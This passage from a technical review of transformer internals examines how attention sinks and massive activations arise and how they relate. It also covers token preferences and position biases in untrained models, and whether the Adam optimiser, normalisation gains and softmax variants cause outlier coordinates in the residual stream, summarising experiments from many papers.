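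The difference between 0.87 and 0.82 is small, and the MLPs of the next layers have to amplify it. In Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues explain, each MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input. For the tokens that develop massive activations, an affected output entry is roughly $\lambda (s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a particular direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. An input with three times the component along $s$ therefore gives nine times the output. The affected entries share almost the same $s$, so they become extreme together.

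Sun and colleagues also put every token in the vocabulary in first position and checked for massive activations, which amounts to an exhaustive random-input control. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens produced them, and in the six other models the share was at least 98.4%. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings had barely moved from their random starting values. So being first is almost enough to produce massive activations, provided that training has adjusted the token's embedding.

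### When the sink appears in training

Even before training, each token in the transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token's attention output contains no information from other tokens. To find out when an attention sink develops, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with 10 layers of 8 heads each and about 60 million parameters, excluding the embedding and unembedding matrices. The sink emerged between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and then strengthened. After 20,000 steps, the sink metric was 18.2%, far lower than in the large public models.

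By this measure, training produces the attention sink. But some researchers trace it to a bias already present at initialisation, and a threshold of 0.3 would miss a slight preference for the first token.

The amount of training text also matters. Gu and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed and cut the text from 5 billion tokens to as little as 50 million. With little text, the sink never appeared. At a million tokens per step, training went through the smallest dataset 400 times and the largest only 4 times. Models trained on the same text so often memorise it, and this overfitting could itself prevent a sink.

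Gu and colleagues reject that explanation. In the models trained on 50 and 100 million tokens, overfitting began between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and the metric stayed below 1%. This evidence isn't decisive, because the sink normally emerges in the same period. The models may have started to memorise just when they would otherwise have formed a sink.

The strength of the sink also does not simply track how well a model predicts text. A model trained at a quarter of the default learning rate for four times as many steps reached a slightly lower loss than the default model (3.67 against 3.73), but its sink metric was only 6.3%.

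### Moving the sink by changing the training text

The evidence so far fits the simple explanation that the attention rule puts the sink at the first position and training only amplifies it. Gu and colleagues tested the role of the training text by changing the tokens at particular positions in every training sequence. In some runs they put a new random token there each time, and in others they used the same token throughout.

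| Change to the training sequences | Position of the sink | Heads with a sink there |
|---|---|---|
| None | first | 18.2% |
| Random first token | first | 27.0% |
| Random second token | first | 21.0% |
| Random first and second tokens | second | 14.1% |
| Fixed first token | first | 74.1% |
| Fixed second token | second | 69.0% |
| Fixed third token | third | 69.6% |

With random tokens in both of the first two positions, the attention sink moved to the second, and only 2.0% of heads still had one on the first. It is unclear why the sink formed on the second token rather than the first. With a fixed token in the second or third position, no heads had a sink on the first token.

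Changing only the batch size moved the metric between 16.2% and 18.2%, so the smaller differences, such as the 21.0% for a random second token, may not mean much. The shifts in position are far too large for this variation to explain.

The sink therefore needs no natural input at run time, but its position depends on the text the model was trained on. Random inputs and random weights could not have shown that dependence, so finding it took new training runs.

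The loss function also affects where the attention sink appears. In ordinary training, the model never has to predict the first token. When Gu and colleagues excluded the first five tokens from prediction and treated them as a prefix, the sink appeared among those five instead of only on the first.

Many developers put a fixed token, a special start-of-text marker, at the start of texts. Peng and colleagues measured what happens when the marker is missing. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with a sink fell from 93.7% to 89.4%, with the loss confined to the first two layers. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, it fell from 87.5% to 1.9%. Mistral's sink seems to depend on one particular token, much like the sinks in the fixed-token runs.

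This is hard to reconcile with the 97.5% that Gu and colleagues report for Mistral-7B, since an early version of their paper says that they left the marker out. They used release 0.1, which may behave differently from the other release, or their natural text may have contained the marker after all. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that Mistral models attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so the marker falls outside the window in long texts. But Gu and colleagues say their Mistral model uses a sliding window too, so the window alone can't account for the difference. Until someone tests both releases with and without the marker, the Mistral row is the least reliable in the table of input tests.

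### What sinks do, and whether they need massive activations

A common explanation of sinks is that attention weights must add to 1. A head with no relevant token to attend to must still put its weight somewhere, and a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. Gu and colleagues support this explanation with two changes to the architecture. When they gave each head an extra learned key with a value vector of zero, the sink moved to that key in 73% of heads and left the first token entirely. When they replaced the usual softmax with an unnormalised sigmoid, which lets the weights add up to any total, the sink nearly disappeared. In models with a billion parameters, it fell from 45.1% of heads to 2.5%, and the massive activations disappeared as well.

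The two patterns disappeared together in that experiment, so a sink might require massive activations. Sun and colleagues tested this by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch.

| Version of the model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each layer's output also normalised | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function that squashes each entry separately | 61.0% | 153 |
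| Loss counted only from position 1,024 onwards | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Learned gate on attention outputs, computed from the current vector | 4.5% | 202 |

All five versions predicted text about equally well. Normalising each layer's output, which also restrained variance growth in Kim and colleagues' models, cut the largest activation by a factor of seven but left the sink almost unchanged. Leaving early positions out of the loss produced fewer sinks but activations ten times as large. Sinks and large activations therefore don't guarantee each other, and Sun and colleagues conclude that they occur together largely because of the pre-norm design.

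The normalisation result supports this argument more strongly than the run that ignored early positions, where some of the sinks may have moved instead of disappearing. Gu and colleagues' prefix experiment suggests that tokens the model never has to predict can share the sink, and this run had about a thousand such tokens. A metric that covers only the first token would miss most of a sink shared this way.

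Sun and colleagues interpret sinks as a makeshift gate that lets a head switch off when distant text doesn't help. The last row of the table supports this interpretation, because a model with a built-in gate formed almost no sinks. The gate has to depend on the current vector, though, since 42% of heads still had a sink when each channel had a fixed gate.

If sinks can exist without massive activations, it is less clear why training produces those activations. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proposes that they protect the training process. A token that receives attention from throughout the sequence also receives a concentrated gradient during training. Normalisation divides the token's vector by its length, and Peng and colleagues show that the longer the vector, the less a small change affects its normalised direction. The gradient passing back through normalisation shrinks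 in the same proportion, so a very long vector can counteract the concentration. As this account predicts, a modification aimed only at the gradients suppressed most of the massive activations and kept the sinks.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between those tokens and the sink. In its experiments, removing the sink token's value vector recovered the sinks even when the massive activations were completely suppressed. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns training and the other concerns what the finished model computes.

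Researchers disagree more about whether sinks are useful. Sun and colleagues could remove them without making predictions worse. Peng and colleagues found that a model helped to form its sink earlier performed better than the standard transformer and about as well as a model with gated attention. Both results make sense if heads need some way to switch off and a sink is only one way to do it.

The separation also affects how researchers look for sinks. In ordinary transformers, they can usually find the sink token by looking for the largest activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this works less well in models that replace most of their attention layers with linear attention. The sink tokens' activations in these models rank lower and less consistently by size, so the study identifies sinks by the attention they receive.

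## Untrained transformers that favour one token

By Gu and colleagues' metric, attention sinks appear only once training is under way. Untrained transformers have a different bias, which affects their predictions. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained GPT-2-style model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens and recorded the token it ranked highest after each one. The most frequent prediction came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in an even random draw of the same size from the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

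In 2,000 uniform random draws from 50,000 tokens, the most frequent token usually comes up only two or three times. If we take two as the baseline, the model predicted its favourite token for 117 sequences, or about 6%. That is a clear preference, although the model predicted other tokens for the remaining 94%.

### Model size, sequence length and architecture

Li and colleagues repeated the test with three models, two random seeds and three sequence lengths. The table shows the share of sequences that received the most frequent prediction.

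| Untrained model | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 style (12 layers) | 42 | 2.60% | 4.85% | 5.20% |
| Small GPT-2 style (12 layers) | 43 | 3.00% | 5.25% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters (24 layers) | 42 | 3.95% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters (24 layers) | 43 | 5.20% | 7.45% | 10.20% |
| Small LLaMA-2 (12 layers) | 42 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
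| Small LLaMA-2 (12 layers) | 43 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

In the GPT-2-style models, the preference grew with model size and sequence length. The favourite token depended on the seed. Li and colleagues kept the embedding and unembedding matrices fixed, so only the random weights inside the blocks differed between seeds. At all three sequence lengths, the 1.2-billion-parameter model favoured token 23062 with seed 42 and token 20694 with seed 43. Averaging each token's frequency over many seeds would therefore hide the bias, because different networks favour different tokens. Averaging the frequency of each network's own favourite avoids this problem.

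The LLaMA-2 results hardly support Li and colleagues' description of the preference as robust across architectures. A share of 0.06% is 6 sequences out of 10,000. If all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2's vocabulary were equally likely, the most frequent one would typically come up four or five times in 10,000 draws. The favourite was also a different token at every length, for both seeds.

### How similar vectors produce a favourite

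A token's score is the dot product of the last position's final vector and that token's row of the unembedding matrix. In an untrained model these rows are random and about equally long, so the bias towards one token probably comes from the final vectors. Li and colleagues found that the final vectors of unrelated random sequences pointed in similar directions, and that the similarity increased from block to block. They then averaged the final vectors in each of 100 untrained models. In 76% of the models, the token that the average direction scored highest was the one the model favoured.

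A rough calculation shows why the favourite wins only a few per cent of sequences. In a 12-layer model, the average cosine between the final vectors of two sequences was 0.46. A final vector of length 1 therefore has a shared part of length $\sqrt{0.46} \approx 0.68$ and an individual part of length $\sqrt{0.54} \approx 0.73$. Among 50,000 random rows, the one closest to the shared direction typically lies about 4.2 standard deviations above the average, which gives its token a score of $0.68 \times 4.2 \approx 2.9$ in every sequence. The winning score is usually about 4.2, so the individual part has to add another 1.3. Its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.73, so this requires a value about 1.8 standard deviations above average, which occurs in 3% to 4% of sequences.

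### Why MLPs make unrelated inputs similar

To find out which part of the network creates the similarity, Li and colleagues removed either the attention layers or the MLPs from a 12-layer model. They replaced the token embeddings with Gaussian vectors of the same scale, because two random sequences can be similar just from sharing tokens. The average cosine similarity was 0.46 in the full model, 0.25 with MLPs only and about 0.0001 with attention only. The attention-only model also did not favour any one token.

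The MLP's nonlinear function is responsible. Take two unrelated inputs and a wide layer of random weights. At each hidden unit, the inputs produce two independent numbers, $U_1$ and $U_2$, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. After the nonlinear function $\phi$, the expected cosine between the two hidden vectors is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi(U_1)\,\phi(U_2)]}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(U)^2]} = \frac{\bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi(U)]\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(U)^2]},$$

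because the mean of a product of independent numbers is the product of their means. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Its output has mean $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and mean square $\sigma^2/2$, so the cosine is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/2\pi}{\sigma^2/2} = \frac{1}{\pi} \approx 0.32.$$

The tanh function treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically, so its average output is zero and so is the cosine.

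ReLU gives every hidden unit a positive average, whatever the input, so all hidden vectors lean towards the direction in which every entry is equal. The MLP's second matrix maps that direction to one random, seed-dependent direction in the residual stream. In a stack of MLPs without residual connections or normalisation, the expected cosine rises from 0.32 after one layer to 0.49 after two and approaches 1 with depth. Residual connections slow this rise because each block adds its output to a vector that still differs between inputs.

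GPT-2's GELU is almost a straight line near zero, so its asymmetry matters only when its inputs are spread widely enough. Layer normalisation provides that spread. With 768 normalised entries and weights of standard deviation 0.02, the inputs to GELU have a standard deviation of $0.02\sqrt{768} \approx 0.55$, and the formula above gives a cosine of about 0.11. Without normalisation, the standard deviation in Li and colleagues' model was about 0.011, which gives a cosine below 0.0001. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has 2,048 entries per vector, so its GELU inputs have a standard deviation of about 0.9 and the cosine after one layer is 0.17. This wider spread, together with twice as many layers, may explain why the larger model favoured one token more strongly.

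The same reasoning suggests why LLaMA-2 barely has a favourite token. Its MLPs multiply two projections of the input and apply a nonlinear function to only one of them. For unrelated inputs, the other projection is as likely to be negative as positive, so the products cancel on average, as the outputs of tanh do. Many modern language models use this kind of MLP, so the strong favourites of GPT-2-style models may not carry over to them.

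Image classifiers had already shown a similar bias. In *Initial Guessing Bias*, Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) gave photographs of cats and dogs to small untrained networks. Networks with tanh and average pooling most often split the photographs evenly between the two classes, while networks with ReLU and max pooling most often put all of them in one class. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, so it too favours high numbers. Extra depth strengthened an existing bias but did not create one. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (2025) explains more generally that guesses are nearly balanced when the average scores of the classes differ much less than scores vary from one input to the next.

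A classifier has to lose this bias to become accurate. If it assigns 90% of inputs to one of two equally common classes, it gets at least 40% of them wrong. In Francazi and colleagues' experiments, a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear during training.

### Why averaging strengthens the similarity

Adding attention layers to the MLPs raised the average cosine from 0.25 to 0.46, even though attention layers create no similarity between unrelated sequences. In an untrained model, the dot products between queries and keys are close to zero, so a head weights all available tokens almost equally and outputs nearly the average of their value vectors.

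Suppose a ReLU layer has already given $T$ token vectors of length 1 a pairwise cosine of $1/\pi$. Each vector is then a shared part with squared length $1/\pi$ plus an individual part with squared length $1 - 1/\pi$, and the individual parts are unrelated to each other. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the squared length of the individual part by $T$. For the averages of two different sequences, the expected cosine is therefore about

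$$\frac{1/\pi}{1/\pi + (1 - 1/\pi)/T} = \frac{T}{T + \pi - 1}.$$

At $T = 128$ the formula gives 0.98, the same value that Li and colleagues measured. Replacing the averaging with a second ReLU layer gave only 0.49. The attention-only model showed no similarity between sequences because it had no shared part for averaging to strengthen. The formula's value also rises with $T$, which is consistent with the models favouring one token more strongly on longer sequences.

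Within a single sequence, attention does make tokens more alike even without MLPs. Naderi, Nait Saada and Tanner (2024) analysed this in *Mind the Gap*, using attention-only networks with random weights. A head's attention weights add to 1, so anything all the tokens have in common passes through the layer at full strength. When the number of tokens $T$ is large, the differences between them shrink by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{T}$. Over several layers, the tokens of one sequence move towards a single point, but another sequence's tokens move towards an unrelated point. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) showed in experiments with the language model BERT that strong enough residual connections keep the tokens from merging completely.

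### What remains after training

Because the initial bias depends on the seed, it might identify a model after training. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a model on web text and compared its checkpoints with the untrained original. They looked at the final hidden vector instead of the predicted tokens, since training acts directly on the predictions. They chose the 50 entries with the highest average values in the untrained model. For each entry, they calculated the correlation between its values in the two models over 10,000 random sequences. The correlations were small and overlapped with those for models trained from a different seed, but they were consistently a little higher.

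Their fingerprinting method, SeedPrint, turns this small shift into a statistical test. In a rank-based version of the test, four LLaMA-style models matched their own untrained versions with p-values between about $10^{-9}$ and 0.003. When Li and colleagues paired untrained models with models trained from other seeds, the p-values were between 0.10 and 0.49, even though all the trained models had seen the same text in the same order. The test also linked LLaMA-2 7B to Code Llama, which Meta had trained on another 500 billion tokens (p = 0.002). That comparison starts from a trained model, so it shows that the two models are related but not that anything survived from random initialisation.

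The results for the four seeds are good evidence that trained models keep some trace of their starting weights, but weaker evidence for Li and colleagues' further conclusion that the token preference itself persists. A model favours a token because its outputs are pushed in the same direction on every input, and a correlation across inputs ignores any constant added to the outputs. The test instead detects similarity in how the two models' outputs vary from one random sequence to another. The method also worked on LLaMA-style models, which had almost no favourite token at initialisation.

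### The proposed link to attention sinks

Li and colleagues also propose that attention sinks grow out of a bias at initialisation. This bias concerns the first position and is separate from the preference for a particular output token. It comes from the same averaging that Peng and colleagues use to explain how trained models recognise the first position. When attention is spread evenly over unrelated value vectors, the variance of the output at position $i$ is $1/i$ of the variance at the first position. Measurements in an untrained attention layer matched this almost exactly.

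To test the proposal, Li and colleagues trained small LLaMA-2 models from scratch with a correction that multiplies the attention output at position $i$ by $\sqrt{i}$. This made sinks much rarer. A second version, which multiplies by $\sqrt{i/2048}$, almost eliminated them. Models with either correction predicted text about as well as the standard model.

However, the correction stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the initial state from the effect of averaging in later steps. A more direct test would apply the correction for the first few hundred steps and then remove it. The two versions of the correction also equalise the positions to the same degree and differ only by a constant factor of about 45, so one would expect them to work equally well if unequal variance were the whole cause.

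The timing rules out the strongest form of the proposal. The averaging effect exists at step 0, but Gu and colleagues found measurable sinks only later in training, and only with enough training text. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) also reports that attention to the first token builds up during training. The initial bias doesn't fix the sink's position either, since changes to the training text can move it.

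Training could still amplify an initial bias. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper with two of the same authors, supports this. In the trained LLaMA-2 7B, the researchers blocked one token in the middle of a text from attending to any earlier token, so that its attention output was no longer an average. That token became a new sink. Exaggerating how far a token's attention output differed from the average output had the same effect, but increasing the length of the output vector did not.

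They traced the amplification to a few MLP units with exceptionally large weights, which responded strongly to the first token and hardly at all to later ones. An untrained network draws its weights from one distribution and has no such units. So averaging makes the first token different even before training, and learned weights turn that difference into a sink. These experiments show how a trained model uses the difference, but not whether the difference at initialisation led training to produce those units.

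### Architectural effects that training keeps or removes

Some biases of untrained networks survive training in a recognisable form. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) measured how strongly a small change to each input token affects the final output of Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model. Before training, tokens at the beginning and end of a 2,048-token sequence had far more influence than those in the middle. Removing the rotary position embeddings made almost no difference.

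Repeated averaging gives the early tokens their influence. In a two-layer network with even attention and no residual connections, a token at relative position $x$ affects the last output in proportion to $\ln(1/x)$, which is 4.6 for a token 1% of the way through the sequence and 0.7 for one halfway through. Early tokens have more effect because their information can reach the end through many more intermediate tokens. Residual connections produce the peak at the end by giving the last token a direct route to the output.

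The pretrained Qwen2-0.5B kept this U-shaped curve but also had sharp spikes, some at the boundaries between documents. Chowdhury also considers the early peak to be the true origin of attention sinks. But the curve measures influence on the output, and in the derivation every head attends equally to all the tokens available to it, so a network can have the early peak without any attention sinks.

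A 2026 comparison based on GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, found the opposite for the merging of tokens. The researchers ran ordinary texts, including a Wikipedia article, computer code and part of the *Iliad*, through the trained model and through a copy whose random weights had the same norms as the trained ones. They were testing a theorem that all tokens in a simplified transformer converge to a single point as the number of layers goes to infinity.

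With random weights, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9 by the fifth layer. In the trained model, pairs that close mostly belonged to the same small cluster, and the other tokens stayed well apart. The researchers also estimated that tokens effectively occupied about 250 dimensions in the trained models they compared, while the number fell quickly in the random ones.

This result fits none of the four patterns in the earlier table, because the anomaly is present with random weights and largely absent with trained ones. Someone who studied only the trained model would miss it. The architecture tends to merge the tokens, and training counteracts this, presumably because a model can't make different predictions from identical vectors. A random network lacks learned mechanisms, but measurements such as token similarity can still be higher in it than in the trained network.

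The clearest sign that the separation is learned comes from ALBERT, which applies the same block repeatedly. Its tokens merged almost immediately when the weights were random. In the trained base version, they stayed apart for the 12 repetitions used in training, but when the researchers kept applying the block, the tokens collapsed to a single point at around the 20th repetition.

The GPT-2 Large result is less certain to apply to untrained models, because the random copy kept the scale of the trained weights. Larger weights widen the spread of the inputs to GELU, which makes unrelated vectors more similar. They also make each block's contribution larger relative to the original embedding. The collapse may therefore be weaker at step 0.

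## Extreme values in fixed coordinates of the residual stream

Some patterns appear in almost every trained language model and in no untrained one, yet depend little on the content of the training text. A well-studied example is the outlier coordinate, an entry of the residual stream vector that is far larger than the others. Tim Dettmers had earlier found coordinates up to 20 times as large as any other. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found outlier coordinates at every token position in GPT-2 Medium, with the most extreme values on the first token, where massive activations occur. The same coordinates were outliers whatever the input text, so the current input is unlikely to be the cause.

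### Why single coordinates should not stand out

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream vector $x$ by multiplying it by a matrix $A$, and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix $B$. If we choose any rotation $R$ and replace $x$ with $Rx$, every $A$ with $AR^\top$ and every $B$ with $RB$, every layer receives the same numbers as before, because $AR^\top Rx = Ax$. Apart from a small complication with layer normalisation, the new network gives the same outputs as the old one, although the coordinates of its residual stream are generally different.

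The loss therefore can't favour one of these versions over another, so we would expect a feature to point in an arbitrary direction, with each of the $d$ coordinates getting about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. With 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would typically change each by about 2.8. A feature has most of its length in one coordinate only if it lines up with that coordinate almost exactly. Researchers say that a network has a privileged basis when its features tend to line up with individual coordinates in this way.

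### Kurtosis and the untrained model

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured this alignment with kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For a vector with entries $x_1, \dots, x_d$ and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^4}{\bigl(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2\bigr)^2}.$$

A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The entries of a random direction do too, because filling a vector with independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling it produces a random direction. Rescaling does not affect kurtosis. If 1,279 entries are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and the last entry is 20, the kurtosis rises to about 74. Some papers subtract 3 and report the result as excess kurtosis.

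A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, because features whose strengths follow a Gaussian distribution would also give 3.

An untrained model with Gaussian weights should have a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. A rotated Gaussian matrix is as likely to be drawn as the original, so at every layer, any token's residual stream vector is equally likely to point in any direction. The untrained GPT-2-style models that favour one output token also have a preferred direction, but that direction is random and rarely lies near a single coordinate. For one vector with 1,280 entries, the kurtosis would vary by chance by only about $\sqrt{24/1280} \approx 0.14$.

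Elhage and colleagues did not report this measurement, but two later papers report similar ones. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) tracked a related kurtosis through training and found it far lower at initialisation than at its peak. They first average each coordinate's size over many tokens, so the minimum is 1. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* ranks the coordinates of one token by size and takes the largest ratio between consecutive ones. In Pythia-410m this ratio rose from near 1 to about 17 by the end of training. Both results agree with the symmetry argument.

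### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual stream coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers, and the number grew with depth. The fixed threshold could account for some of that growth if the vectors get longer from layer to layer, as they do in GPT-2 XL. But kurtosis, which does not depend on the vectors' length, was also far above 3.

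Applying a random rotation to the same vectors reduced the kurtosis to almost exactly 3. Any vectors would have given that result, because a random rotation points every vector in a random direction. The control confirms that the metric responds to alignment with the coordinates, but it gives no evidence about the cause.

Layer normalisation was an obvious candidate for the cause, because its mean subtraction and its separate gain for each coordinate depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues removed the mean subtraction and used a single gain for the whole vector. The new model predicted text equally well, and its kurtosis was similar or slightly higher.

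Another possible explanation was rounding error. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. With the new normalisation, rotating the trained model should change only the rounding errors. Elhage and colleagues tried several random rotations, and the loss rose by much less than it varies between random seeds.

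Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with rotations built in. The shared-rotation model applied the same random rotation whenever a layer read from the residual stream and reversed it whenever a layer wrote back. In exact arithmetic, this model would train just like the original except that its residual stream would be rotated, so any other difference would have to come from rounding or chance. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of 3. The outliers appeared instead in the coordinates in which the layers compute, where the rotated vectors had tails as heavy as the original model's.

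The independent-rotations model used a different rotation for every read and write. Its residual stream also had a kurtosis of about 3, and this time the vectors entering the layers had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. One layer seems to produce only a weak alignment, and strong outliers seem to require many layers to share the same coordinates. Both models reached about the same loss as the original, so a transformer does not need outlier coordinates to predict text well.

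### Why Adam can favour coordinates

Elhage and colleagues were left with the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Most developers train language models with Adam, or with AdamW, which adds weight decay. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient, and updates the weight by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

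where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step, after Adam's usual correction for starting both averages at zero, $m/\sqrt{v}$ is 1 or −1 for every weight, however large or small its gradient.

Suppose two weights have the gradient (1, 0.01). Plain gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, but Adam moves equally far along both. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes about (0.71, 0.70). Adam again moves equally far along both axes, but in the original coordinates that step is (1.41, 0). The direction of Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, while gradient descent takes the same step either way.

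*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows that gradient descent with or without momentum, Muon and Shampoo preserve rotational symmetry, while Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor do not. Singh studied a related symmetry inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together leaves the attention scores unchanged. Two transformers that differed only by such rotations stayed equivalent under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

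This shows that Adam can treat some coordinates differently from others, but not that it will make a few of them enormous. Elhage and colleagues called their own conclusion provisional for a similar reason. They had ruled out the other causes they could think of, but might have missed one.

### Retraining with another optimiser

A random-weight control would show only that the outliers appear during training. To separate the effect of the optimiser from those of the training text and the loss function, researchers have to train new models, changing only one of the three at a time.

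In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (2024), Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model twice on the same simple children's stories, using a different optimiser each time. The excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, although the SGD model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

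Kaul and colleagues ran a broader comparison on a GPT-2-style model with 130 million parameters. They also trained it with a version of Adam that rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, calculates the update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the update back.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
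| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| Adam in rotated coordinates | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others. The model trained using SGD with momentum predicted text better than the one trained using Adam, which suggests that SGD doesn't avoid outliers merely because it trains the model badly. Rotated Adam is the more precise test because it keeps Adam's adaptive step sizes and changes only the coordinates in which Adam calculates them.

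He et al. reached a similar result with SOAP, which runs Adam in coordinates chosen to suit the recent gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model, SOAP reduced their kurtosis measure from 61.4 to 5.1 and slightly improved prediction. Raising $\epsilon$, which makes Adam's step sizes less adaptive, also reduced the outliers, but by much less.

### The optimiser is not the only cause

These results confirm that Adam's per-coordinate scaling contributes to the outliers, but they don't show that changing it is always enough to prevent them. All the models Kaul and colleagues compared also had a single normalisation gain shared by all coordinates and a modified softmax, which lets a head's attention weights add up to less than 1. When they kept rotated Adam but restored a separate gain for each coordinate, the kurtosis was 188 with layer normalisation and 381 with a version that doesn't subtract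 the mean.

Elhage and colleagues had removed the separate gains, still found outliers and concluded that normalisation was not the cause. But their test shows only that outliers can form without the gains when the model is trained with Adam. The gains might still cause outliers without Adam. If either cause is sufficient, removing only one leaves the outliers in place, so testing them one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

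The modified softmax also mattered. Kaul and colleagues trained 130-million-parameter models for longer, all with a single gain, and reported kurtosis separately for the first token and the other tokens.

| Optimiser and softmax | GPT-2 style, first token | GPT-2 style, other tokens | Llama 2 style, first token | Llama 2 style, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, ordinary | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
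| Adam, modified | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Rotated Adam, ordinary | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Rotated Adam, modified | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In the GPT-2-style model, rotated Adam removed most of the outliers from ordinary tokens but left those of the first token almost unchanged. In the Llama-style model, it had no effect unless the softmax was also changed. This is hard to explain, because by the symmetry argument, a model with a single gain and a rotated optimiser should have a kurtosis near 3 under either softmax. Either something else in the model treats particular coordinates differently, or the rotations do not completely remove Adam's bias toward them.

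Results from larger models are also mixed. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With Adam, the excess kurtosis was 1,819. They also tested Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of scaling its entries separately. The excess kurtosis was 1,575 with Muon for everything except the embeddings, which stayed on Adam, and 361 with Muon throughout.

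It fell to 0.04 when they kept Adam for the embeddings, used a single normalisation gain, and added learned matrices next to the embedding and unembedding to spread large values over many coordinates. With only the single gain or only the added matrices, outliers remained. The full recipe still worked when they extended training to a trillion tokens.

One comparison fits the Adam explanation poorly. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimisers and measured the ratio of the largest entry to the median entry in the vector just before the final linear layer. Muon gave the lowest ratios, as expected, but Shampoo, which also respects rotations, gave the highest, above AdamW. He and colleagues found that the most extreme outliers rarely occur so late in the network, so the ranking may be different in the middle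 layers. Vlassis and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate raised the ratio with every optimiser, so a fair comparison has to tune the learning rate for each one.

*S2D* (2026) summarises this literature by calling the size of outliers a preventable artefact of AdamW. Large outliers do seem preventable, given the models of Park and colleagues, but their results also show that replacing AdamW alone may do little to prevent them.

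### What the training text and the seed decide

He et al. also varied the training text, and their conclusions held for computer code, books, Wikipedia and educational web pages. In a separate experiment on image classification, where SGD and Adam learned at similar speeds, the SGD-trained network again had weaker outliers than the Adam-trained one. The effect therefore doesn't depend on language or on predicting the next token. But all of these datasets have natural structure, so Adam may still need some structure in the data to produce outliers.

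The text also doesn't seem to determine which coordinates become extreme. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* compares models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, at the token that receives the most attention. Three versions of Pythia-410m had no coordinate in common among their top three. In one of them, the final top three coordinates were already the top three by about training step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so.

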